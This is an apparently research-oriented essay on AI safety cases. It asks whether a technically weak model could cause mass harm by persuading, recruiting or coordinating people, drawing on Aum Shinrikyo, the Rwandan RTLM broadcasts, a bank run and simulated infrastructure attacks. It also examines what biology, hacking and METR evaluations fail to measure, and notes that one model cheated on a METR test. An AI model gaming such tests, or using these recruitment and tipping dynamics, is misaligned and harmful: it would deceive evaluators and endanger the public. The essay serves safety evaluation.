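Deliberate misuse of life science research is very unusual. In *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research*, Swiss life scientists pointed out that many of the relevant tools had been available for years, yet the anthrax letters were still the only large-scale misuse of research. Only one of the participating scientists had been involved in a case of suspected deliberate misuse. Motive therefore seems scarce among people who work with dangerous biology every day.

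Both attacks support the idea that some people need only a motive to kill many others. They are weaker evidence about persuasion, because as far as investigators could tell, nobody persuaded either man to do it, and the BEA found that the co-pilot had a severe mental disorder. The death tolls were also far below the thousands that a safety case might specify. But if a model made pilots ten times more likely to do what the Germanwings co-pilot did, there could be about one such attempt a year, and tests of the model's biology or hacking abilities would not detect that risk.

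### Would capable people resist?

A defender of the reduction argument can accept all this and still deny that motive will rise. Skilled people may rarely want to commit mass murder because they are hard to persuade, not just because nobody has tried. They have careers, families and colleagues to lose. Years of training in medicine or biology may also select for people who want to prevent disease, or instill that desire in them. If so, a model could talk to every virologist in the world without persuading any of them to commit mass murder.

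The share of people with the motive depends on how many meet a persuader and what fraction of those give in. AI can easily increase the number who meet one. Few skilled people have the motive today, but the fraction who would give in could still be high or practically zero, because most virologists have never had a long private conversation with anyone who wanted to recruit them for a massacre.

In the invented example above, there are 30,000 skilled people, and a tenfold rise in motive means nine more motivated people in every million. A model that spoke to all of them would need to convert only about one in 110,000 to cause that rise. Even a group extremely resistant to persuasion could be converted at that rate. Experiments on AI persuasion can't measure rates this low because they usually involve, at most, several thousand people.

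Some evidence suggests that motive can change quickly. Righetti cites a rise in jihadist attacks in the West from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, about half of them by people inspired by the movement but unconnected to any group. Trained people can be won over too, since the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo recruited scientists. But the war in Syria and Iraq did much to inspire the jihadist attacks, and few of the attackers had rare skills. We also can't estimate from either example what share of virologists could be won over.

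Unwillingness to commit mass murder also does little to stop people from being tricked into helping with it. A chemist who would report a terrorist to the police might do a routine job for a client with a believable story. Righetti's radicalization rates count people who knowingly try to cause an epidemic, so they don't indicate how many would unknowingly help someone else cause one.

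## Can a leader without technical skill get a weapon by recruiting experts?

Shoko Asahara, who founded the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, had no scientific training. He was an acupuncturist and yoga teacher, and the universities where he applied to study medicine had turned him down. His followers nevertheless made the nerve agent sarin and killed 20 people with it in 1994 and 1995. They also spent years trying to make biological weapons, but those weapons apparently harmed nobody.

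So a leader without technical skill can get at least a chemical weapon by recruiting experts. How Aum did this and why it did far less damage than it intended are relevant to whether a technically weak AI model could do the same.

### How the scientists came to join

Asahara's yoga group had 15 followers when it began in Tokyo in 1984. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*, disciples spoke of his compassion and his gift for explaining teachings that seemed to solve their worries. Many hoped to reach enlightenment and help save the world. By 1995 Aum had about 10,000 members in Japan, and around 1,100 of them had left their families to live in its communes.

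Aum said it canvassed at leading universities because the best students could understand its complicated doctrines. Times Higher Education's *Students warned off cult charmers* describes members handing out questionnaires and free calendars at the University of Tokyo. The US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) found that Aum also recruited through yoga classes, computer shops and noodle restaurants, and that it appeared to target people with particular skills. Masami Tsuchiya, who led the sarin production, had a master's degree in organic chemistry and reportedly joined because Aum had better research facilities than his university.

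Few of these people, if any, joined in order to kill. Aum became violent in steps. In 1988 a follower died during religious exercises, and the leaders hid the death. When a member who had helped with the cover-up decided to leave and speak out, Asahara ordered his murder. Later in 1989 followers murdered a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and baby son. Asahara justified the killings with *poa*, a doctrine that killing people could save them from bad karma. Tomomasa Nakagawa, a doctor, said he felt elated when Asahara chose him to kill the lawyer, because he took it as a sign of his spiritual progress.

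Aum set up its first weapons laboratories in 1990, after running for parliament and losing humiliatingly. Bleek argues in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that each crime lowered the inner circle's resistance to the next. Each crime also made leaving harder, because the members were now criminals.

Most doctors and scientists would probably refuse if a stranger asked them to take part in mass murder, but that doesn't fully protect against a leader who recruits them gradually. Asahara first asked his recruits to take up yoga, and a background check at that point would have found nothing alarming.

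### What Asahara supplied and what he lacked

Asahara himself contributed very little of what the weapons programs needed:

| Need | Where Aum got it |
|---|---|
| Motive | Asahara, who taught that the apocalypse was coming and that killing could save souls |
| Money | Members' savings and homes, fees for religious training, businesses and extortion |
| Chemistry | Tsuchiya, the organic chemist |
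| Biology | Seiichi Endo, a virologist |
| Land and buildings | Kiyohide Hayakawa, who had a master's degree in architecture |
| Legal protection | Registration as a religious organization, and lawyers such as Yoshinobu Aoyama |
| Warning of police action | Members in the armed forces |
| Labor | Ordinary members, who often did not know what they were helping to make |

He got everything below the first row by persuading people directly or by spending money he had persuaded them to give him. The Japanese government estimated Aum's assets at about $1 billion. Olson (1999), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, reports a cult leader's estimate of $1.5 billion.

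Under the reduction argument, a group has the means only if at least one member already has them. But in Aum, only the organization as a whole had the means, and it had been built through persuasion. Tsuchiya was a graduate student who knew chemistry but had no factory, no millions of dollars and no compound that police hesitated to enter. Asahara had all three but knew no chemistry. So it is misleading to say that Tsuchiya could have acted without a recruiter.

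The authorities were also watching less closely than premise 6 requires. In summer 1993, Aum sprayed what it hoped was anthrax from the roof of its Tokyo headquarters. According to *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993*, local officials registered 41 complaints about the smell on June 30 and another 118 the next day. When Aum refused to let them inspect the building, they checked the surroundings and found no obvious danger to health beyond the smell. Bleek adds that the police took samples that nobody tested until after the 1995 subway attack.

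Former members told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that Aum had recruited about 100 current or former members of Japan's Self-Defense Forces, although the forces admitted to only 20. The investigators also found that some of these recruits warned Aum of a police raid planned for March 1995, and that Aum attacked the subway in response. If so, a leader with no technical skill recruited not only experts but also some of the people whose job was to stop Aum.

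### Why the sarin killed people and the biological weapons did not

Aum released sarin in Matsumoto in June 1994, near the homes of three judges hearing a case against it, and killed seven people. Its attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed 13 and injured thousands. Its biological program began earlier, but *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* counts ten failed attempts to use anthrax or botulinum toxin.

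Much of what we know about the difference comes from a team led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, which interviewed senior members of the cult, including some on death row. At the launch of the team's report, covered in Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig said that a trained chemist could work from written instructions, but that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel". Scholars call this tacit knowledge, a skill people gain only by practice, often beside someone who already has it. Tsuchiya's training suited his task, but Endo had studied viruses, and the program needed someone who had worked with bacteria.

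This distinction is less sharp than it sounds. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* points out that other scholars think tacit knowledge matters in every science, and that the sociologist Harry Collins finds it even in the use of a bread machine. Aum's chemists also had trouble. They designed a plant to make thousands of kilograms of sarin a year, but an accident in summer 1994 shut it down. Aum then tried and failed to recruit Russian chemical weapons engineers. Olson notes that most of the scientists and engineers it did attract were young and inexperienced, and that it had little success recruiting biologists.

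Asahara's leadership made these gaps in skill worse. Leaders exaggerated their projects' progress to please him. The cult sprayed its supposed botulinum toxin around Tokyo even though it had not harmed mice or sickened a member who fell into a tank of it and nearly drowned. In 1990, police who did not know about the weapons arrested three leaders over a land purchase, and Aum dismantled its facilities out of fear. According to Bleek, Asahara seems to have revived the biological program on a whim in 1992, and members also spent time on plasma guns and earthquake machines.

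Even after years of indoctrination, Asahara could not rely on every recruit to carry out his plans. Shortly before the sarin attack, Aum planned to release botulinum toxin in a subway station, but the attack failed because the member responsible chose not to put any toxin in the devices.

Bleek doubts that a better-run cult would have succeeded, because Aum faced so many obstacles that clearing one would only have brought it to the next. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley puts more weight on organization in her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), which compares Aum with the American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African programs. She argues that success depends on teams who share practical knowledge over many years (discussed in Eden, Egert and colleagues, *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, 2016). Secrecy makes this difficult, and so do leaders who choose staff for loyalty. Aum lost some of its practical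 knowledge by moving its work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji. Even after almost three decades, the United States had no biological weapon that suited its armed forces.

Jacques Hymans, one of the reviewers, finds the book less reassuring than it seems because it never defines success. An army may have no use for a weapon that nobody can aim and whose effects nobody can predict, but such a weapon could still kill a great many civilians. He cites a 1979 anthrax leak from a Soviet facility that might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had been blowing toward the city. By Ouagrham-Gormley's own account, the Soviet program was badly managed, so poor organization is not complete protection. However, the program had a state's resources and a long national tradition of research in the relevant sciences, and no cult has had either.

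### Other groups that looked for experts

Al-Qaeda found a scientist for its biological weapons program through people it trusted. According to the 9/11 Commission, Hambali, a leader of the allied group Jemaah Islamiyah, introduced it to Yazid Sufaat, a Malaysian with a degree from a California university. In 2001 Sufaat spent several months trying to grow anthrax near Kandahar. The American invasion of Afghanistan ended the work, and Malaysian police arrested him that December. Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's deputy head, had written of such weapons that "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly warning how easy they were to make. Aum Shinrikyo's leader, Shoko Asahara, suspected instead, after his own failures, that the Americans exaggerated the threat to mislead groups like his.

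The Islamic State had more to offer experts because it governed territory. Abu Malik, who had worked in Saddam Hussein's chemical weapons program, shared his expertise with the group until an American-led airstrike killed him in January 2015. Suleiman al-Afari was a geologist at Iraq's industry ministry when the group captured Mosul in 2014. He told *The Washington Post* in 2019 that the militants had become the government and that he wanted to keep getting paid. He helped them make chemical weapons until American forces captured him in 2016. The Islamic State used chemical weapons many times in Iraq and Syria, but it killed far more people with guns and bombs.

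By his own account, Al-Afari did not need to be converted before he went to work for his new employer. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that skilled people are hard to convert.

A group can also do some harm with very modest skill. In 1984, leaders of the Rajneeshee religious commune in Oregon had food in local restaurants contaminated with salmonella, hoping to keep voters at home during a county election. A nurse who ran the commune's medical services played a central role in the plot. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* reports 751 infections and 45 hospital stays, with no deaths. The attackers wanted to make people briefly ill, so a nurse's training was enough.

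Technically trained people are not rare in violent movements. Among 178 violent Islamists in the Muslim world whose university subject is known, 78 (44%) had studied engineering, compared with about 18% of male students in their home countries. But there is little sign that the groups chose them for their skills. Personal trust seems to matter more in recruitment, and many of the engineers did work unrelated to engineering. The Irish Republican Army, which drew mostly on working-class men with little education, was very destructive without engineers. So technical people may be easier to recruit than you would expect from their careers, but having them doesn't by itself make a group much more dangerous.

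### What the cases do to the reduction argument

The strict version of the argument, that persuasion adds no risk, is hard to maintain after Aum. It implies that Tsuchiya would have made sarin and used it on commuters even if he had never met Asahara, and nothing about his life before Aum suggests this. Asahara was human, so a defender can reply that the case shows only that human recruiters already find such people, but he found very few. He never got the Russian engineers or experienced biologists he wanted, and most young Japanese had no interest in Aum's fasting, beatings and doomsday teaching, so a more persuasive recruiter would have had plenty of people left to approach.

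The evidence supports the quantitative version of the claim much better. Aum had about $1 billion, more than a thousand full-time devotees and years of lax policing, but its chemical weapons killed 20 people, not thousands. Al-Qaeda's biological program produced no usable weapon, and the Islamic State's chemical attacks killed relatively few people.

But this is a small number of cases. If Aum's two programs, al-Qaeda's and the Islamic State's had each had a one in four chance of killing thousands of people, there would still have been about a 32% chance that all four fell short (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75). So the record can't rule out a chance of success that high, which no developer would accept. The failures do make it unlikely that recruiting a few experts is usually enough.

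The answer also depends on which experts the weapon requires. Aum's record suggests that one well-chosen chemist can bring a rich group much closer to a chemical weapon, while a biological program may need a whole team that has worked together for years. A developer could therefore make a stronger case that persuasion adds little to the risk from biological weapons than to the risk from chemical ones, where the death toll is usually smaller but a single recruit makes more difference. Thresholds that assume specialists are hard to recruit also depend on whether a weapon needs one expert or a team.

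### Would an AI recruiter do as well?

An AI model could do some of what Asahara did. He won followers largely by talking to them, and a model can talk to thousands of scientists at once. He offered only one doctrine, and its harshness put most people off, whereas a model could offer an idealist a cause, a frustrated researcher a laboratory and an unemployed engineer a salary. Tsuchiya's reported reason for joining and al-Afari's reason for staying in his job suggest that ordinary offers like these can work if someone pays for them.

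The rest of Aum's hold on its members was physical and social. Members lived together, cut off from their families. The leaders beat them, deprived them of sleep and gave them drugs. Senior disciples competed for Asahara's approval by suggesting people to kill, and members who tried to leave risked being kidnapped. A virologist who talks to a chatbot every night still sees colleagues at work and can stop replying. Years of private conversation might isolate some people almost as thoroughly, but we can't tell from these cases how many.

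A human leader who uses a persuasive model would not face this problem. The leader could provide the commune, the money and the legal cover, and use the model to find and win over the specialists whom Asahara never reached. Of the two forms of the persuasion route, this one is closer to the historical cases. It also requires less of the model, which only has to be good at recruiting people.

Any recruiter who openly asks experts for help with a weapon risks being reported. Suppose, for illustration, that one expert in 100 agrees and one in ten of the others tells the police. On average, the recruiter would be reported about ten times before finding an accomplice. Aum avoided this by asking for nothing alarming at first. A model could do the same, or it could hide the purpose of the work entirely, as Aum did with many of the workers in its production buildings.

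But hiding the purpose also hinders difficult weapons work. Ouagrham-Gormley argues that such work needs people who talk freely about what went wrong, and people who don't know what they are working on can't do that. The recruiter would have to carry information between them and understand it well enough to notice mistakes. A model that fails tests of biology would be poorly suited to this. It would also have Asahara's trouble with flattering reports, since it couldn't tell whether its experts were making progress. Here a technical inability claim does limit the persuasion route, but only for work that needs close supervision, and Tsuchiya did not need a leader who could check his chemistry.

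Ouagrham-Gormley, who teaches at George Mason University, doubts that AI removes the need for expertise. She argues that new tools bring new problems, which take further expertise to solve (George Mason University, 2024). Models have improved greatly since then, but the reduction argument concerns models too weak to help with weapons. With such a model, the recruits would still have to supply the practical skill, and the recruiter would still have to find the right people and keep them working together in secret.

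## How much harm can many persuaded people do by ordinary actions?

Aum Shinrikyo needed a trained chemist to make sarin, but some harms require no training. Almost anyone can use a machete, take money out of a bank, turn on an appliance or drive down a different street. Premise 6 of the reduction argument, that people with the means are few and watched, doesn't hold for these actions. A model also wouldn't need to know biology or hacking to encourage them.

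A defender therefore has to argue that such actions don't add up to a catastrophe, or do so only when something much larger than persuasion is already at work. The evidence, none of which involves persuasion by AI, comes from a radio station, a bank run, and simulations of a power grid and a road network.

### Radio and the Rwandan genocide

Between April and July 1994, extremists in Rwanda's Hutu-dominated government organized the killing of at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority. Militias probably did most of the killing, but hundreds of thousands of ordinary civilians also took part, mainly with machetes and clubs. The country's most popular radio station, RTLM, called Tutsis cockroaches, demanded their extermination and made it clear that nobody would punish the killers.

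It is hard to tell how much of the violence RTLM caused, because the station's founders could choose where to put the transmitters, and areas with good reception might have been more violent anyway. Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, got around this by using Rwanda's hills, which block radio signals. He calculated what share of each of 1,065 villages could receive RTLM and compared villages in the same district, allowing for altitude and distance from the transmitter. The remaining differences in reception depended mostly on whether a hill stood in the way, which should be unrelated to how willing the villagers were to kill.

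Yanagizawa-Drott measured participation by how many people local courts later prosecuted. There were about 77,000 prosecutions for organized violence, mostly by militia members, and 433,000 for violence by individuals. A village with full coverage had 62 to 69% more prosecutions than one with none. Few villages had close to full coverage, so the effect on the whole country was smaller. He attributes about 51,000 participants to the station, or 10% of the total. The share was 29% for militia violence and 6.5% for individual violence. Reception of the state's own station, which was much less extreme, had no detectable effect, so the content of the broadcasts seems to have mattered.

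If deaths rose in proportion to participation, RTLM caused about 50,000 of them. Yanagizawa-Drott calls this assumption speculative, because there is no reliable count of deaths by village.

The political scientist Scott Straus doubts that radio was a main cause. In 2002 he surveyed 210 convicted perpetrators in 15 prisons, and about 85% of those who answered the question said that radio had not led them to take part. Straus reports in *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects* that nobody named it as the most important reason. Most said that an official, a local leader or a group of violent men had recruited them face to face. The most inflammatory broadcasts on record date from mid-May onward, when most of the killing was over. Straus concludes that radio had a real but marginal effect, mainly by encouraging hard-liners and showing who held power. He kept to this view in *What is the Relationship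 Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019), published after Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate.

The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to. About 15% of the perpetrators said that radio led them to attack, which isn't far from 10%. Yanagizawa-Drott found that most of the effect on militias was indirect. Of roughly 22,000 extra militia participants, about 16,000 joined because people in neighboring villages could hear the station. A man recruited by one of those neighbors could truthfully say that radio didn't lead him to join. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* (2011) also doubted that an early version of the estimate contradicted Straus, whose main claim is that the broadcasts mattered only within a wider context of violence.

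A different criticism, from Danning (2018) in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, is that reception in a village does not measure listening. Rwandans listened in bars, at work and in other people's houses, and passed on what they heard. One militia member spent his mornings on the roof of his shop with a radio to his ear, then came down to tell people the news. Danning also tested how often Yanagizawa-Drott's model correctly predicted which of two villages had more participants. It was right 64.4% of the time with reception included and 64.5% of the time without it.

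This is a good reason to distrust the exact figure of 51,000. It is weaker evidence that RTLM had no effect, which Danning doesn't claim. Only a tenth of the median village's area had reception, so even a real effect might improve a prediction only slightly. If people without reception heard the messages anyway, comparing villages would understate the station's influence. But Danning suspects that some of the errors follow the terrain, and those errors could bias the estimate in either direction.

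### How a small change in willingness can tip a crowd

Yanagizawa-Drott found that militia violence hardly rose where only a small part of a village could hear RTLM, but rose sharply once coverage was high. The margins of error are wide, but you would expect a jump like this if people are more willing to join in when many others already have.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter published a formal model of this in 1978. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must already be acting before that person will act too. Someone with a threshold of 0 acts alone, and someone with a threshold of 5 waits for five others. Here are two invented crowds of ten people:

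| Crowd | Thresholds | People who act |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 |
| A, after one person's threshold falls from 2 to 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
| B | 0, 2, 2, 4, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 |
| B, after one person's threshold falls from 2 to 1 | 0, 1, 2, 4, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 3 |

In crowd A, the first person acts and nobody follows, because everyone else is waiting for at least two others. If one of them comes to need only one other person to act first, that person joins, the two of them bring in a third, and so on until all ten are acting, though the average threshold has fallen only from 4.6 to 4.5. The same change in crowd B leads only three people to act, because nobody there has a threshold of 3.

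A survey would find almost no difference between the two crowds, so neither a persuader nor a safety evaluator could easily predict which one will act together. But if a persuader lowered every threshold above 0 by one, all ten people would act in both crowds. A model that slightly influences a great many people could therefore matter more than one that completely persuades a few. Experiments that report an average change of opinion would not detect this effect, and people also don't always act on their opinions.

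This sensitivity also helps anyone trying to prevent the harm. In the version of crowd A where everyone acts, raising one person's threshold from 1 back to 2 leaves only one person acting.

### The run on Silicon Valley Bank

Bank runs are a common example of this kind of tipping. A bank lends out most of its deposits, so it can't repay everyone at once. A customer who expects many others to withdraw has good reason to withdraw first, even if the bank would otherwise be sound.

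Silicon Valley Bank failed on March 10, 2023. Many of its customers were technology startups whose founders knew each other and talked on Twitter, where some openly discussed taking their money out. *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst* (Cookson, Fox and colleagues, 2023) found that other American banks with high exposure to Twitter before the run lost 4.3 percentage points more of their stock market value during it. High exposure also predicted larger withdrawals that quarter from banks already vulnerable to a run.

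Cookson and colleagues used stock prices as an indirect measure of withdrawals because hourly withdrawal figures were not readily available. Twitter exposure also isn't random in the way that a hill between a village and a transmitter is. Banks discussed a lot online may have customers who react faster for other reasons, although the result held when Cookson and colleagues accounted for other features of the banks and the market.

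An earlier version of the paper reported a larger loss of 6.6 points and an effect from negative tweets. In the 2025 revision, attention to a bank made the run worse, especially when people shared the tweets widely, but negative sentiment did not. If that is right, a model that wrote unusually convincing warnings about a bank might do less harm than one that got many people talking about it.

In *Risky Tweets in Quiet Times*, Gam, Liu and Xu (2026) studied 2009 to 2022, outside systemic crises. When a bank performed badly, more attention on Twitter made customers quicker to withdraw non-core deposits, the less stable part of a bank's funding, but not core deposits. The effect was stronger at banks with a greater mismatch between hard-to-sell assets and debts they might have to repay at short notice.

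Both studies suggest that public attention makes things worse for banks that are already in trouble. They don't show that persuasion could bring down a healthy bank, and neither is about a deliberate campaign. Silicon Valley Bank's customers also had a real reason to worry, since rising interest rates had reduced the value of the bank's assets.

### Simulated blackouts and traffic jams

The evidence for harm to infrastructure, by contrast, comes from surveys and computer models rather than actual blackouts or traffic jams. *How weaponizing disinformation can bring down a city's power grid* (Raman, AlShebli and colleagues, 2020) examines what would happen if false discount notices led people in Greater London to use more electricity during peak demand.

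Raman and colleagues asked 5,124 people how likely they would be to change their electricity use after such a message, and how likely they would be to forward it. People may overstate their likelihood of doing either in a survey, so the researchers converted the answers into probabilities in three ways. The most cautious method turned an answer of 5 out of 10 into a 12.5% chance. If the message first reached 30% of the population, between 9.4% and 26.8% of people would end up following it. With electric car adoption at 15%, the resulting blackout would affect between 5.6% and 100% of residents.

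This range is so wide because power lines have thresholds too. A line carries extra load up to a limit and then shuts off. Unlike a rioter or a bank customer, a person turning on an appliance doesn't need to know that anyone else is doing the same.

The results also depend on how much spare capacity the grid has. Raman and colleagues assumed that no line could carry more than 10% above its usual peak, and in one simulation 35.4% of consumers lost power. That figure fell to 5.9% with 15% spare capacity and to 1.4% with 20%. More spare capacity could therefore remove most of the danger, whatever people believe. But upgrading a grid is expensive, and Raman and colleagues suggest that making consumers more aware of disinformation may be more realistic.

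A persuasive model might add almost nothing to such an attack's chance of success, because the message in the survey was a short standard notice that a spammer could write without AI. But near the point where power lines begin to fail, small gains in compliance matter a lot. If a model's more personal messages tripled the share of people who complied, from about 9% to about 27%, a small blackout in this simulation could become a total one.

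Traffic seems easier to disturb, but the damage is much smaller. In *Traffic networks are vulnerable to disinformation attacks*, Waniek, Raman and colleagues (2021) showed 3,301 people an accident alert, and 89% rated their likelihood of changing route at 6 or more out of 10. The researchers then simulated a day of Chicago traffic with false alerts about ten locations. In their preprint, about 1,100 trips took at least an hour longer if a quarter of drivers complied, and about 29,300 if three quarters did.

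At 50% compliance, 9.3% of drivers had slower journeys, but 7.3% had faster ones because avoiding certain streets can make traffic flow better elsewhere. Waniek and colleagues also proved that choosing the most disruptive set of streets is computationally intractable, so an attacker would have to use an approximate method.

### Did these harms need something already in place?

A defender of the reduction argument can say that persuasion did very little by itself in any of these cases. Straus gives three main causes of the Rwandan genocide: a civil war that intensified after the president's assassination, a state that could mobilize people in every locality, and a long history of sorting people by ethnicity. RTLM created none of these. Because the government supported the station, listeners could believe its promise that killers would go unpunished. They could also believe its threats, since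 militias and the army killed thousands of Hutus who opposed the genocide. A chatbot could repeat the same promises and threats, but they would not be true without a state to back them.

Yanagizawa-Drott's figures partly support this objection. RTLM accounted for a much larger share of militia violence than of violence by ordinary civilians, so it seems to have worked best on people who already belonged to an armed group. Similarly, Danning cites research which found that Nazi radio propaganda increased denunciations of Jews most in places with a history of antisemitism, and reduced them where antisemitism had been low.

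The objection is probably right that persuasion rarely causes mass harm in a stable and peaceful setting, but the reduction argument still fails. In such a setting the persuader lacks a militia, a weak bank or an overloaded grid, and testing the model's skill in biology or hacking doesn't show whether those exist. Someone who wants to cause harm can look for a place where they do. The user might also be a government or militia that already has the organization and wants a better way to recruit, which is roughly how Rwanda's extremists used RTLM.

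Governments might not stop a campaign large enough to move thousands of people, even if it is easy to notice and slow enough to stop. RTLM was easy to notice, and governments had time to respond but chose not to. The station went on air in July 1993, nine months before the genocide began. During the killing, Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the UN peacekeepers, urged other countries to jam its signal. The US Department of Defense estimated that jamming would cost about $4 million, and State Department officials decided against it. Opponents argued that it would violate Rwanda's sovereignty and the right to free speech.

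A bank run may not leave enough time. The burst of tweets about Silicon Valley Bank began on March 8, two days before the bank failed. The simulated blackout would take one evening.

A model that persuades people in private conversations would be harder to notice than a radio station. The developer could monitor those conversations unless users ran a copy of the model on their own computers. But secrecy would make persuasion less effective when people act only if enough others do. People join a riot or a bank run because they see others joining or expect them to, and RTLM's listeners knew that their neighbors were hearing the same broadcasts. Someone who hears a call to violence only from a private chatbot doesn't know whether anyone else has heard it. A hidden campaign would therefore work better for disrupting the power grid, where people can act without knowing about each other, than for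 inciting mass violence. To get a crowd to act, a model would probably have to do something public, which would give others a chance to respond.

### Which of these harms are large enough?

Official definitions of severe harm differ, but Clymer and colleagues' example of thousands of deaths or billions of dollars of damage is enough to separate the cases:

| Harm | Evidence | What it required | Severe enough? |
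|---|---|---|---|
| Mass violence | Observed, with the share due to radio in dispute | A government, militias and a war | Yes |
| Bank run | Observed, with the effect of Twitter measured mainly through stock prices | A bank with losses and many uninsured deposits | Possibly, in money |
| Blackout | Simulated | A heavily loaded grid | Unknown |
| Traffic jam | Simulated | Drivers who trust alerts | No |

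Traffic jams would cost far less than $1 billion. If each of the 29,300 badly delayed trips took three extra hours, and each hour was worth $30, the cost would be about $2.6 million. Even if shorter delays made the total a hundred times larger, it would be about $260 million. Some people could die because ambulances were blocked, but the simulation did not cover this.

Raman and colleagues did not estimate how long a blackout would last, how many people it would kill or what it would cost. A few hours without power would probably not meet the standard, while several days without power in a city the size of London might. The failure of a large bank can cost billions of dollars, but much of that loss comes from bad investments the bank made before the run. A safety case should count only the loss the run added, and Cookson and colleagues' estimates don't give that amount.

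Mass violence is the clearest case in which ordinary actions reach the required severity, but it also depends most on a powerful organization, which affects how a safety case should count it. Clymer and colleagues say that an AI system causes a catastrophe if the catastrophe would have been unlikely without it. By that definition, the radio station RTLM did not cause the Rwandan genocide, since Yanagizawa-Drott estimates that about 90% of the participants would have taken part anyway. Yet RTLM may have been responsible for tens of thousands of deaths. If a persuasive model made an existing conflict that much worse, a safety case using this definition would not count those deaths against the model.

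## Do planning and coordination count as technical skill, and are they tested?

A large crime needs somebody to decide what happens in what order, who does each part and what to do when a part fails. In Aum Shinrikyo, Asahara and his senior disciples did this job badly. A better organizer might have achieved more with the same chemists.

An AI model could be that organizer. It would supply the plan, the division of labor and a good deal of ordinary knowledge, while people did the work using their own skills. This casts doubt on the second premise of the reduction argument, that persuasion gives people a motive but no means. A model that can persuade people to join a project can perhaps also tell them what to do next, and a workable plan is part of the means.

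A defender can answer that the model then supplies the plan, so technical tests should already show whether it can do so. Whether those tests measure planning therefore matters more than whether we call planning a technical skill.

### What an organizer contributes

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* defines strategic planning to include making a plan of attack, adapting it to difficulties or new information, and pursuing it across many separate conversations and copies of the model. A model could fail a biology test because it has never learned how a certain virus behaves, and that failure would be almost no evidence about its planning. A failed hacking exercise can be more informative, because a long break-in also requires planning.

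Coordination means giving each piece of work to someone who can do it, telling them what they need to know, and noticing when someone has failed or lied. Standard biology and hacking tests don't require coordinating anyone, so an AI failing them is hardly any evidence that it can't coordinate people.

A model could also synthesize non-specialist knowledge by combining facts that are easy to find separately but that nobody in the group has put together, such as delivery times, rental rules, prices and staff schedules. A model that can't combine facts about viruses may be poor at combining facts of any kind, so a failed biology test is some evidence that it can't do this either. But if the model failed only because it lacked the specialist facts, it may still be good at combining ordinary ones.

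### What the technical tests measure

Developers mostly use a few kinds of test for biology and hacking:

| Test | What the model does | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | Answers questions about biology, chemistry or computer security, often by multiple choice | Choosing a goal and putting steps in order |
| Laboratory troubleshooting | Reads about an experiment that went wrong and works out why | Finding staff, buying supplies, and discovering that something went wrong in the first place |
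| Capture-the-flag exercises | Breaks into a deliberately vulnerable computer system to find a hidden piece of text, the "flag" | The people who use the system, and every step away from the computer |

The harder capture-the-flag exercises require planning, since the model has to chain several weaknesses together and recover from dead ends. A model that passes one has therefore shown some ability to plan. Failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the knowledge, the ability to plan, or both.

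Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being a good planner and, independently, a 10% chance of knowing enough about hacking, and that it passes a test only if both are true. If it fails, the chance that it is a good planner drops only to about 47%. If it had been 90% likely to know enough about hacking, the same failure would have lowered the chance that it is a good planner to about 9%. Failure is therefore least informative about planning when a developer has removed the model's hazardous knowledge, because such a model would probably fail however well it planned.

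Trials where people work on a task with the model's help come closer to measuring an organizer's contribution. Participants in a trial like Anthropic's bacteriophage exercise can ask for a schedule as well as facts. But if they do better with the model, it may be hard to tell which kind of help was responsible.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) comes close to naming the missing ability with "Long-range Autonomy", which it defines as the ability to carry out a sequence of actions long enough to bring about a serious threat, such as a cyberattack, without a human directing it. In the April 2025 version this is only a research category, which OpenAI studies but hasn't set a threshold for. OpenAI's listed response is to require a report on safeguards against misalignment if the model has High or Critical capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. A model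 that planned very well but was weak in all three fields would not trigger the report.

### How long a task can a model finish alone?

The best-known measurements of planning come from the evaluator METR. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR pays skilled people to do each task and records how long they take. METR then runs an AI agent on every task six times and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, the horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

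The tests are nearing the limit of what they can measure. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, and only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long. METR could give no reliable figure for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated. The estimate is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success.

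Finishing a 16-hour software project takes planning, so a technically skilled model that did badly on these tasks would probably be a poor planner. But the tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so a model without technical skill would fail them however well it planned. They are also self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR points out that most jobs require dealing with other people, and it found that agents did worse on messier tasks.

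METR also leaves out jobs that are easy to split up. It would count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. This makes sense for measuring a single worker, but part of an organizer's skill is turning a big job into small ones. A company can finish a year-long project with employees who each do a day's work at a time. Similarly, a model with a two-hour horizon might help a group do something far larger, as long as somebody keeps track of the pieces.

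### The Remote Labor Index

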